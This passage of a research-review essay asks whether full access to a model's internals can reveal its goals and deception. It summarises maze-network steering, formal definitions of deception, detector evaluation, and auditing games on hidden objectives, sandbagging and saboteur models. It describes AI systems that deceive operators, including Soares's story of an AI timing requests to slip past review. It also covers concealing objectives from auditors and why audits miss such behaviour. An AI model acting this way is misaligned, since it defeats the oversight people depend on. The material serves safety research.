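The theorem concerns behaviour, but perfect access also shows the steps that lead to it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix, where a poker player called Alice has a strong hand and calls against Bob instead of folding. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand.

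We could find out which by looking at Alice's algorithm. In one version, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50%. In the other, it estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if that chance is below 50%. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this helps only if the variables with names like "cards" and "chance of winning" actually represent those things. Without the names, we face the problem of ontology identification again.

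Suppose we know what every variable means, and we see the navigation program compare 20 minutes with 30 and pick 20. The theorem allows us to say that it wants long journeys but systematically chooses against that goal. We reject that description because we follow an unstated rule that a system wants less of whatever its choosing step minimises. With that rule, perfect access lets us choose between R and −R. It can also rule out the indifferent planner, because comparing scores is a different computation from looking up a fixed response.

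We supplied the rule, however, and it doesn't settle harder cases. Suppose the program adds ten minutes to any route that crosses a certain toll bridge. The ten minutes might represent a dislike of tolls, or the program's only goal might be speed and the ten minutes might be a false belief about the bridge. We can see every step and know what every other number means, but we don't know whether the ten minutes belong to the program's goal or to its beliefs about the world.

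The essay *Learning human preferences* describes the same problem using a diagram of an agent with boxes labelled "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". If someone erases the labels, we can swap the first two boxes without changing the connections. We can also shrink both to wires and let the action selector contain everything else, which is nearly the same as the indifferent planner. The essay's remedy is to add assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs. This would help with a program that learns, because we could show it that traffic on the bridge moves quickly and see whether the ten minutes disappear. The test is uninformative for a program that never learns.

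One commenter asks what happens if no part of the system corresponds to preferences, and observers only calculate them from the rest of the system. Another replies that separating out preferences often makes a system much easier to describe. For example, when hockey teams switch ends between periods, we can keep our description of how they play and change only which net each team shoots at.

The hockey example suggests a better rule for dividing a network. The goal would be the part we can change to make the system pursue a different outcome with the same skill. Researchers can already test this on small networks.

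### Redirecting a network from the inside

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

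About halfway through the network, the researchers found that 11 of 128 channels had activations that showed where the cheese was. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps onto the maze. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze and checked whether the network's most likely move changed at the junction where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

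Mini and colleagues then set one activation out of 32,768 to a high value. The network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. It could still find its way, but its destination had changed, as the hockey rule requires.

Editing the channels gave only partial control. It worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The channels might be better described as a belief than as a goal, because they show where the cheese is, and a network that had learned to avoid cheese could contain the same channels. This network approaches the cheese because of how later layers use that information, and nobody has located that mechanism as precisely.

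The evidence for language models is weaker. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids written as text to reach a goal square. Probes could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's activations, usually placing the goal within two steps of its true position. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct on the recovered map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of these moves probably matched the map by chance, though, because on a fairly open grid two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal.

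Editing the activations had much less effect than in the maze network. Editing a single layer at the positions the probes had read didn't change the model's choices, which shifted only when the researchers edited every layer at once. So the map is readable, but it isn't clear how the model uses it.

In another test, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. As in the toll bridge example, getting the key might be a second goal, or the model might have wrongly believed that the key would help.

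Rajcic and Søgaard think it is a mistake to look for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. But someone with perfect access could give each network examples from both tasks and see which it sorted correctly. The experiment is better evidence that simple classifiers have trouble identifying a network's task from its raw weights.

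### Could we do without the word "goal"?

With perfect access, we can calculate what a model will do with any input, so perhaps we don't need to know what its goals are.

The maze network provides some support for this. In training, "it wants the cheese" and "it wants the top-right corner" predicted its behavior about equally well. In 5,000 new mazes where the two predictions differed, predicting that the network would always reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A formula based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues interpret this as several goals that depend on context, but the formula predicts equally well whether or not we describe the network as having goals.

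It also does well in some unfamiliar situations. In the weather example from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the station's wind gauge later jams at "no wind". If the AI aims to describe the real weather and knows about the jam, it will ignore the gauge. If it aims to repeat the readings, it will answer that there is no wind. We can give it the jammed readings and the news about the gauge and see what it answers, without first deciding which goal it has. This works for any situation we can write down as an input, so predicting a model's output is an engineering problem, as it was for the sleeper agent.

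But we may not learn what we want to know from the output. The SmartVault's owner could know every command the system will give and still not know whether the diamond will be safe. Knowing the system's goal would help here. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can't predict the moves but can confidently predict who will win. That prediction relies on the grandmaster still wanting to win in positions that neither player has seen before. Arghal and colleagues report a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that changes in circumstances strictly limit what anyone can infer about a system's goals from its behaviour.

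The owner could ask what the system does whenever it can either keep the diamond safe or get a good rating by faking it, instead of asking whether it wants the diamond to be safe. Answering this doesn't require a theory of wanting or separating the goal from the planner, and perfect access would let the owner try as many situations as time allowed. But the owner would still have to know whether the diamond was really safe in each one, which is what the honest reporter was supposed to tell them. This approach therefore avoids much of the problem of defining goals, but only by relying on a solution to ontology identification. Lying is harder to define by results, because a lie and an honest mistake can have exactly the same result.

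## What internal facts would make a model deceptive?

Suppose the SmartVault's owner asks whether the diamond is safe, and the system answers "yes" when the diamond is gone. The system may have lied, made a mistake, played a character, or repeated a phrase it learned in training to associate with questions about the diamond. What the owner should do next depends on which it was, because better information would help a mistaken system answer correctly but could help a lying one lie better.

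A lie usually means a statement that the speaker believes to be false. Deception can happen without a statement, but it requires a purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. This requires a belief about how things are, an intention to make someone believe otherwise, and an act that serves the intention. Only the act is visible from outside. To find the belief and the intention in a network, we would have to know what counts as each.

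### An army that pretends to be strong

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a formal definition that Ward and other colleagues proposed in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ (a claim that is either true or false) if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
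3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention here depend only on what an agent would do. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so it would be content with the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

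Their example is a war game. S is an army that is strong with probability 90% and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats. T sees this and decides whether to attack, scoring a point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone. S scores 2 points if T holds back and 1 point for doing what suits it, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In the solution they study, S always defends and T attacks only if S retreats. T does well to leave a defending army alone, because nine times in ten it is strong. A weak S faces these results:

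| What a weak S does | What T does | Points for avoiding attack | Points for the action that suits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defends | Holds back | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Retreats | Attacks | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retreats, with T certain to hold back | Holds back | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When a weak S defends, T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and T would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. The last row shows that S defends with the intention of preventing an attack, since S would rather retreat if T were certain to hold back. S doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it had observed. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

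But by the same test, S doesn't believe that it is weak either, because its choice doesn't depend on whether it is weak. We know only from the rules of the game that S has observed its weakness. If S were a neural network, we would want to know whether anything inside it registered the weakness, and we couldn't learn that from its behaviour in this game.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks the three conditions in every possible state of a game, and they used it to block deceptive policies during training. In this game and one other, the agent learned the best honest policy. They also tried removing the agent's influence over the other player during training. In the second game, the agent then learned nothing, because it could score only by influencing the other player, and honest advice is a form of influence too.

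The check works because the games are tiny and somebody has already labelled every variable. With such labels, detecting deception in a larger system would be an engineering problem, but the SmartVault's owner doesn't have them. The second condition also concerns T, so even perfect access to S can reveal an attempt to deceive but not whether it succeeded.

### What would count as a belief?

We can find out whether a person thinks rain is likelier than snow by offering a dollar for a correct bet on either. A language model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore suggest looking for beliefs inside the network. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

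- **Accuracy:** It marks most statements correctly as true or false, on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** Its verdicts fit together. If it marks "A is to the left of B" as true, it also marks "B is to the right of A" as true and "A is not to the left of B" as false.
- **Uniformity:** The same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** The model relies on it to decide what to write, so reversing it should make the model perform worse.

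They argue that a probe's accuracy alone is not enough. In earlier work, they added statements containing "not" to a set of common facts, and the accuracy of other researchers' probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. More varied statements can expose that error, but they can't easily show whether a probe detects "true" or "true and easy to check online".

Use is the most relevant standard for deception and the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model both to inform people and to deceive them, but that the model will behave very differently in the two cases. To recognise a belief by its use, we therefore need to know roughly what the model is trying to do, but we often infer what someone is trying to do from their actions and beliefs.

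In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that finding a model's concepts doesn't tell us which propositions it represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, such as whether it believes it, wants it or is only supposing it. This distinction is essential for identifying deception. A system that predicts "the owner will think the diamond is safe" may be honest, but one that has this as a goal while knowing that the diamond is gone is not.

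Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would list a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. The idea has a precedent in a 1974 puzzle by David Lewis, who imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and asked how to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Perfect access to an AI system would give us the equivalent of those physical facts. Chalmers thinks we could then work out the system's attitudes if we also had a complete theory of what gives an internal state its content, but we have nothing close to one.

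Most theories of representation rely on information, use or both. A state might represent cats because it is active when cats are present, or because it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Theories based on information work fairly well for things a system perceives but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Theories based on use often leave several interpretations open. Many philosophers also think that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. The x in the greenhouse program, for example, represents temperature partly because somebody connected a thermometer, and the code doesn't record that connection.

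Christiano and colleagues at ARC use a much less formal criterion for knowledge. They count the predictor as knowing about tampering because it couldn't otherwise have predicted what the camera would show.

### One theft and four verdicts

These accounts can disagree about a single case. Suppose a robber rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens, and then takes the real one. The predictor correctly forecasts a picture of a diamond. It has no single variable for "the diamond is gone", and keeps track of this kind of theft in a different way from a break-in through the roof. Applying each account to the predictor gives a different answer:

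| Account | Does the predictor believe the diamond is gone? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's criterion | Unclear | It had to account for the rigged camera, but the picture would be the same if the robber had then left the diamond alone |
| The war-game definition | No | It would make the same forecast if it had observed that the diamond was still there |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | In a weak sense | It tracks the truth piecemeal, without a uniform representation |
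| Chalmers's approach | It depends | If the system is only considering a plan, the predictor may be supposing the theft, not believing in it |

The owner wants to know about the diamond, but ARC's criterion and the war-game definition agree much better about the camera. If the robber had taken the diamond without rigging the camera, the predictor would have forecast an empty pedestal.

If the system then tells the owner that the diamond is safe, whether it has lied depends on which account we accept, because a lie requires believing that the diamond is gone. The war-game definition of deception requires only that the system not believe the diamond is safe, so the system could deceive the owner without having any belief about the diamond. More detail about the predictor's calculations wouldn't settle which of these accounts to use.

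### Lies, roles and learned phrases

Smith and colleagues sort cases of deception using a scheme from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks. A poker player bluffs because of what the other players will believe.

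We could find out more about the dog by watching whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similar tests could help distinguish the possible reasons for a system's false statement that the diamond is safe:

| Reason for the statement | What should change the answer |
|---|---|
| It is trying to deceive the owner | Learning that the owner already knows about the theft |
| It is mistaken | Seeing good evidence of the theft |
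| It is playing a character | A request to drop the role |
| It is repeating a learned phrase | Removing the cue that triggers the phrase |

Perfect access would let us run as many of these tests as we like, but the results can still be hard to interpret. In one example from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and locking eyes with the President. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was probably writing fiction. When they asked Gemini who was most likely to have written prompts like this, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real users.

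A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to answer otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt may really have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its false answers weren't lies.

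In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about a virus, said that the right answer would help them build a biological weapon, and demanded a single-letter answer. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted the user to believe the wrong answer would have left out that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was seeking a compromise between refusing and following the instruction, though they allow that it might have wanted to deceive the user and been unable to suppress the explanation.

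### Testing a detector without an answer key

Researchers most often propose detecting deception with a probe trained on activations from honest and deceptive responses. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested linear probes, which use a weighted sum of the activations, in settings including an insider-trading scenario. The model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, which gives it an opportunity to lie.

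To score a probe, researchers have to decide which responses are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception to do this, and that this shortage is the main obstacle to progress. If the model treats Alpha as a character, a probe that responds to Alpha's denial might be detecting acting rather than deception. The sleeper-agent probes raise a similar doubt, because the sleeper-agent model may have been responding to a cue without intending to deceive anyone.

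Behaviour that looks cunning can be a habit. Researchers trained one model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. Smith and colleagues suspect that it had simply learned to write that way, because the task was so narrow, though it could have planned this each time.

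They consider several ways around the problem of labels:

- Researchers could try to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. They would still need to know what it believes, and whether a character's lines count as its own statements.
- They could rely on the reasoning that many models write out before answering. A written plan to deceive is usually unambiguous, but a detector trained on such examples might recognise only deception that a model puts into words.
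- They could train a model to believe something false by giving it invented documents. They would then have to check whether the belief had taken hold, using the same methods as for any other belief.
- They could study agents that do more than talk. An agent whose actions contradict its statements gives better evidence of what it believes, although there may be many other explanations for what it did.

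Smith and colleagues are most hopeful about studying agents in complicated settings. They accept that a detector trained on simple deception might work on strategic deception, but object that nobody could currently show that it did. Developers would therefore have little justification for taking a costly step, such as withdrawing a model, because of the detector's warnings.

Collecting more examples won't help unless someone can say which ones are deceptive. The builder therefore needs an account of belief and intention before the remaining work is just an engineering problem.

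### Deception without a deceptive part

A probe can generalise only if different deceptions have something in common inside the network, and they might not. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect them even if no part of the program represents the idea of a discovered attack. Smith and colleagues think deception could similarly be a regular feature of a model's behaviour without having a common internal cause.

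Nate Soares (2023), in *Deep Deceptiveness*, argues that this could defeat attempts to train deception out of an AI. If deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its goals, that is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding useful facts may come to exploit it. Training the AI to avoid deceptive thoughts doesn't make the fact go away. Soares illustrates this with a story:

1. An AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory. Its training has given it an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought that looks deceptive.
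2. The AI notices that very long instructions lead to long delays. The delays occur because people are reviewing the instructions, but whenever the AI starts to think about avoiding review, the mechanism stops it.
3. Another process in the AI notices that work on the problem keeps stalling. It tries a method that has helped elsewhere, which is to restate the problem as an abstract network of points and connections and search for a solution.
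4. Some of the points stand for the operators, and numbers on the connections record how carefully they tend to check. The search finds that the AI should send a dozen or so small requests first and then wait for a particular weekday.

The mechanism has never had to recognise deception in an abstract network. Making it do so might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route computer traffic. Noticing delays, restating problems and searching for solutions are useful abilities that developers would want to keep. Soares doesn't expect events to follow this story, but thinks any capable set of mental tools could combine in some unwanted way.

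The SmartVault is a simpler example. Its predictor, rating model and search can together choose a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, even if none of them represents fooling the owner as a goal.

With perfect access, we could watch the AI in Soares's story search its network, but we couldn't tell that it was avoiding review unless we knew which points stood for the operators. If the breaker grants us those labels, the builder could check what each plan would lead the operators to notice and believe, instead of looking for deceptive thoughts. That procedure would take an enormous amount of work, but it is one we could follow. Soares agrees that the problem may be soluble, either by ensuring that deception wouldn't serve the AI's goals or by understanding its thinking well enough to notice when harmless patterns start to combine. He thinks the second option would take far more understanding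 than people usually assume.

One commenter objected that the AI in the story has a strong desire to finish its project but no comparable desire to be honest. An AI that valued honesty as much as its project would use its intelligence to find ways its plans might mislead people, and would gladly avoid them. Another commenter doubted that training could easily produce such a desire, because avoiding deception covers a vast and poorly defined range of behaviour, while inventing something is a fairly specific goal. An AI might therefore come to treat its trained aversions as obstacles. The first commenter agreed that nobody knew how to instil the desire reliably. The objection is a good reply to the idea that intelligence must defeat honesty, but it gives us grounds to trust a particular AI only if we know that AI's goals.

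Mark Xu of ARC, commenting on a draft, asked why the AI would use an abstract network instead of something more mundane. Xu also thought that most people who hope to train honest AI want it to report its own reasoning faithfully, not just to avoid deception. Soares replied that shallow training in honest reporting would fail in much the same way as the AI became more capable.

### Are clear cases enough?

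Smith and colleagues think that strategic deception by AI systems is identifiable in principle, as it is in intelligent animals, even though beliefs can be vague. They give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. There may be no exact answer to whether this person believes the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house. But if the same person has just used the card to open the office door, we can be fairly sure they don't believe it is at home.

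In a clear case, an agent might tell the owner that the diamond is still in the vault while sending a robot to collect it from a warehouse. When the agent learns that the owner has looked in the vault, it changes its story. The agent's actions show where it thinks the diamond is, and its statements depend on what the owner knows. On any of these accounts, it would be hard to deny that this agent is deceptive. A detector that reliably caught such agents would be valuable even if nobody could classify the borderline cases.

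However, a model may not stay among the clear cases. If developers penalise only deception that everyone recognises, training may favour behaviour that people would disagree about calling deceptive. One example is the plan in Soares's story to send a request on a day when operators check less carefully. This might give the operators a false belief, or it might just take advantage of their being busy.

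The SmartVault's owner could avoid this argument by asking about the world instead of the system's motives. Christiano and colleagues chose questions about the diamond and the camera partly because answering them doesn't require deciding whether the AI is "lying" or what it is "trying" to do. In Soares's story, the operators could ask whether anyone would review the instructions properly, and reject the plan if the answer was "no". They would need an honest answer, but they wouldn't have to agree on whether the plan was deceptive.

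## How would we know what to look for, and when to stop looking?

The operators in Soares's story could catch the AI's plan by asking whether anyone would review its instructions, but only if they thought to ask. Even a perfectly honest reporter answers only the questions it is asked, so people still have to work out which questions matter and when they have asked enough. Complete data doesn't solve this problem, as an experiment on a well-understood machine shows.

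### A chip with every transistor on record

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly, record all 3,510 transistors at every moment, and interfere with any of them. They recorded the chip while it started up three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

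Engineering students learn that such a chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes the contents of a few small stores called registers, often using circuits that add numbers. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead them to this description.

| Method | What it suggested | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by how they connect | There are several types of transistor | There is one physical type |
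| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors are necessary for just one game | They do simple jobs, such as helping to add, that aren't specific to any game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five shown as examples have no direct connection with brightness |
| Test whether activity in one region helps predict activity in another | In Pitfall, the accumulator (which holds results) doesn't affect the registers | It does affect them |
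| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Several of these findings are correct, but none leads to the idea of a register or an adder. Jonas and Kording remark that a guess at the right structure would have been fairly easy to test, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had any.

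The study doesn't show that the chip can't be analyzed. Jonas and Kording deliberately used the methods in a simple way, and they didn't run their own programs on the chip. Disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating the same sum. Perfect access to an AI model would allow experiments like that, but someone who designs an experiment to isolate addition must already suspect that the chip adds.

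### Finding one thing and ruling out everything

Perfect access helps a lot when the question is specific. For example, a builder needs only enough time and computing power to find out whether changing the year ever changes what the sleeper-agent model writes.

"Is there anything dangerous in this model?" is a harder question. One example is enough to show that there is, but to show that there isn't, the builder needs either a complete list of dangers or a definition that covers the ones nobody has thought of. The builder can't know that a list is complete, and a definition in terms of mechanisms would be subject to the disagreements about what counts as deception. The builder could instead define a danger as any outcome that people would object to if they knew all the facts. Applying that definition requires an honest reporter that can also recognise what people care about, even when they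 wouldn't think to ask, as with the owner who had never heard of molecular handedness and so wouldn't have asked about a mirror-image dog.

Researchers also have to worry about what they left out. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, though there may be one in the other 70%. Another imaginary team checks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and misses a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless description. Searching a readable stand-in for the model can also mislead, because the stand-in may produce the same outputs by different steps. Barez and colleagues want reports to state exactly what the search covered, for example "the components with the top 10% of attribution scores" (a measure of how much each component contributes to an output). They also hold that a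 model's own account of itself can't establish that it has no hidden objective.

Perfect access would let the first team examine the remaining 70%, and nobody would need a stand-in. The feature with the harmless description would also be visible, but the team would still have to recognise what it was for.

Even a precisely defined danger may take too much computing power to rule out. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions from cryptography, that someone can plant a backdoor in certain kinds of network without any efficient test being able to detect it, even with access to the weights. By the sorting test this is an engineering problem, because the obstacle is computing power, though there may never be enough of it to solve the problem.

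### What happens when auditors know that something is hidden

In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and another team tries to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the supposed preferences of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model learned 52 false claims about these preferences, such as that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to conceal what it was doing.

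Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Their methods included testing its behaviour, applying interpretability tools and searching its training data. Three teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed.

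Perfect access to a model's internals doesn't include its training data. An auditor who finds a training document about chocolate and reward models can read the planted claim in it. Such claims also affected the weights, but someone with only the internals would have to recognise them as patterns of numbers.

AI agents replayed the game in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

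Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for a broader test, *AuditBench*. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each one and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

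Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped with some of the easier models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than ordinary chat, partly because the agent didn't know how to interpret the evidence. On a model that faked its programming solutions, one tool reported features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a very good clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard, as Jonas and Kording also found with their chip.

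A better investigator would probably have followed up that clue, so the figures may improve quickly. But they measure only half of the problem, because every model in AuditBench has something to find and the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent that suspects every model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) asked auditors to tell models that hide some of their ability during tests from innocent ones. Although the auditors knew what behaviour to look for, in the first phase they classified only one of five models correctly, missing one guilty model and accusing all three innocent ones. When they were allowed to train the models, they got two right. The team that prepared the models had given the innocent ones odd habits to make them look suspicious, and an auditor who expects to find something can easily mistake such habits for signs of guilt.

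Auditors have done much better when models don't try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to openly sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor with an automated assistant identified all five correctly within two hours. Working alone, the assistant exposed only one saboteur. It had collected about 2,100 conversations, some of which contained clear sabotage, but its summaries obscured these among many milder oddities. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

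None of these games compares auditors who know that something is hidden with auditors who don't. The closest evidence comes from giving auditors hints. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to provoke another into misbehaving and other models score the result from 1 to 10. The auditing AI already had a description of each behaviour. In tests for cheating on impossible programming tasks, the researchers also gave it records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark, and the average cheating score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 in one pairing of auditor and target.

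They then removed the records and left only the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. Most of the increase remained, so a paragraph about how such cheating arises helped nearly as much as examples of the target doing it. The records had no such effect when the researchers framed the cheating differently, and there was no consistent effect for two other behaviours, so hints don't always help. But a clean result can still be misleading. In another pairing, giving the auditor a real codebase to use cut the average from 4.8 to 1.3, and someone who saw only the second figure would have thought the target much better behaved.

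Researchers can search without a hint by comparing a model with an earlier or similar one and examining the differences. *Diff Mining* applies this to the model from the first auditing game, and the words that stand out include "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of the planted claims. Words for colours appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, because one claim was that Spanish answers score higher if they mention a colour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports similar success with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of mousse. The feature for the objective ranked first in all six runs.

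That ranking compared prompts that brought out the objective with prompts that didn't, so the researchers already knew where to look. Comparison also needs a reference model that lacks the problem. If every version of a model has the same dangerous tendency, comparing them won't reveal it.

### How much a clean audit should reassure us

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden danger, and that an audit finds it 58% of the time and never flags a harmless model. The audit passes 42 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones, so about 4.5% of the models that pass are dangerous. On AuditBench's hardest group of models, the average success rate was only 22%. At that rate, 78 dangerous models pass, and about 8% of the models that pass are dangerous, only slightly below the 10% before the audit.

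Ten more audits of the same kind may miss the same things as the first, because misses aren't just bad luck. Some behaviours are harder to find than others. In AuditBench, the ordinary chat agent found one behaviour, excessive concern for animals, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, giving in to users who are wrong, in only 17. The calculation also needs a detection rate, which researchers can estimate only for the kinds of behaviour they have thought to plant. Anthropic names this as one of the two main difficulties with its audits: "Did our audit catch everything?"

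### Looking for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to catch dangerous behavior without a list of dangers to look for. It would flag an output when the model produces it for a different reason than usual, even if nobody knows what that reason is. Filan (2023), an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, describes the hope that such a flag would reveal a treacherous turn, in which a system that has behaved well begins to act against its overseers.

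ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies the idea to the diamond in the vault. It has two steps:

1. Collect cases in which nobody has tampered with the cameras, and find the reason why the predictor forecasts a diamond in those cases.
2. When a new plan also leads to a forecast of a diamond, check whether the same reason accounts for it.

Imagine three cameras that each show the diamond in half of the trusted cases. If nothing connected the three forecasts, all of them would show it in one case in eight (½ × ½ × ½). In fact they all show it in half of the cases, so something inside the predictor must connect them. Suppose the connection is a single internal quantity, q, and all three forecasts show a diamond whenever q is high. If all three cameras show the diamond for a new plan but q is low, the detector raises an alarm, because under the usual explanation we would expect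 three empty pedestals.

Nobody has to know that q stands for the diamond, so if the method worked, it would avoid much of the difficulty of ontology identification, which is a strong reason to want it.

It does require an exact account of what a "reason" is, which ARC lacked when it tried to select reporters by why their answers were consistent. Heuristic explanations are meant to supply one. As in the camera example, we start by assuming that quantities in a network are independent, estimate how the network behaves, and revise the estimate as we find connections. Unlike a proof, this doesn't guarantee the answer, and a later discovery can overturn it. An explanation is good if it accounts for what the network does without leaving large coincidences unexplained.

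One of the breaker's replies is that the detector may also flag harmless novelties. Suppose a museum borrows the diamond and returns it the same afternoon, which happened in none of the trusted cases. The diamond is in the vault, but for a new reason, so the detector may raise an alarm. If harmless novelties are common, the owner again has to work out which alarms matter.

The explanation may also be too general. "The cameras show a diamond because the system chooses plans whose videos people like" is true of every trusted case, but it's also true when the system has arranged a theft and a fake image. To catch the theft, the builder needs an explanation in which the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Choosing between these explanations is the identifiability problem again, unless a formal standard for explanations happens to select the right one.

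The method also depends on the trusted cases actually being innocent. If the system had faked some of those videos, faking would count as one of its usual reasons.

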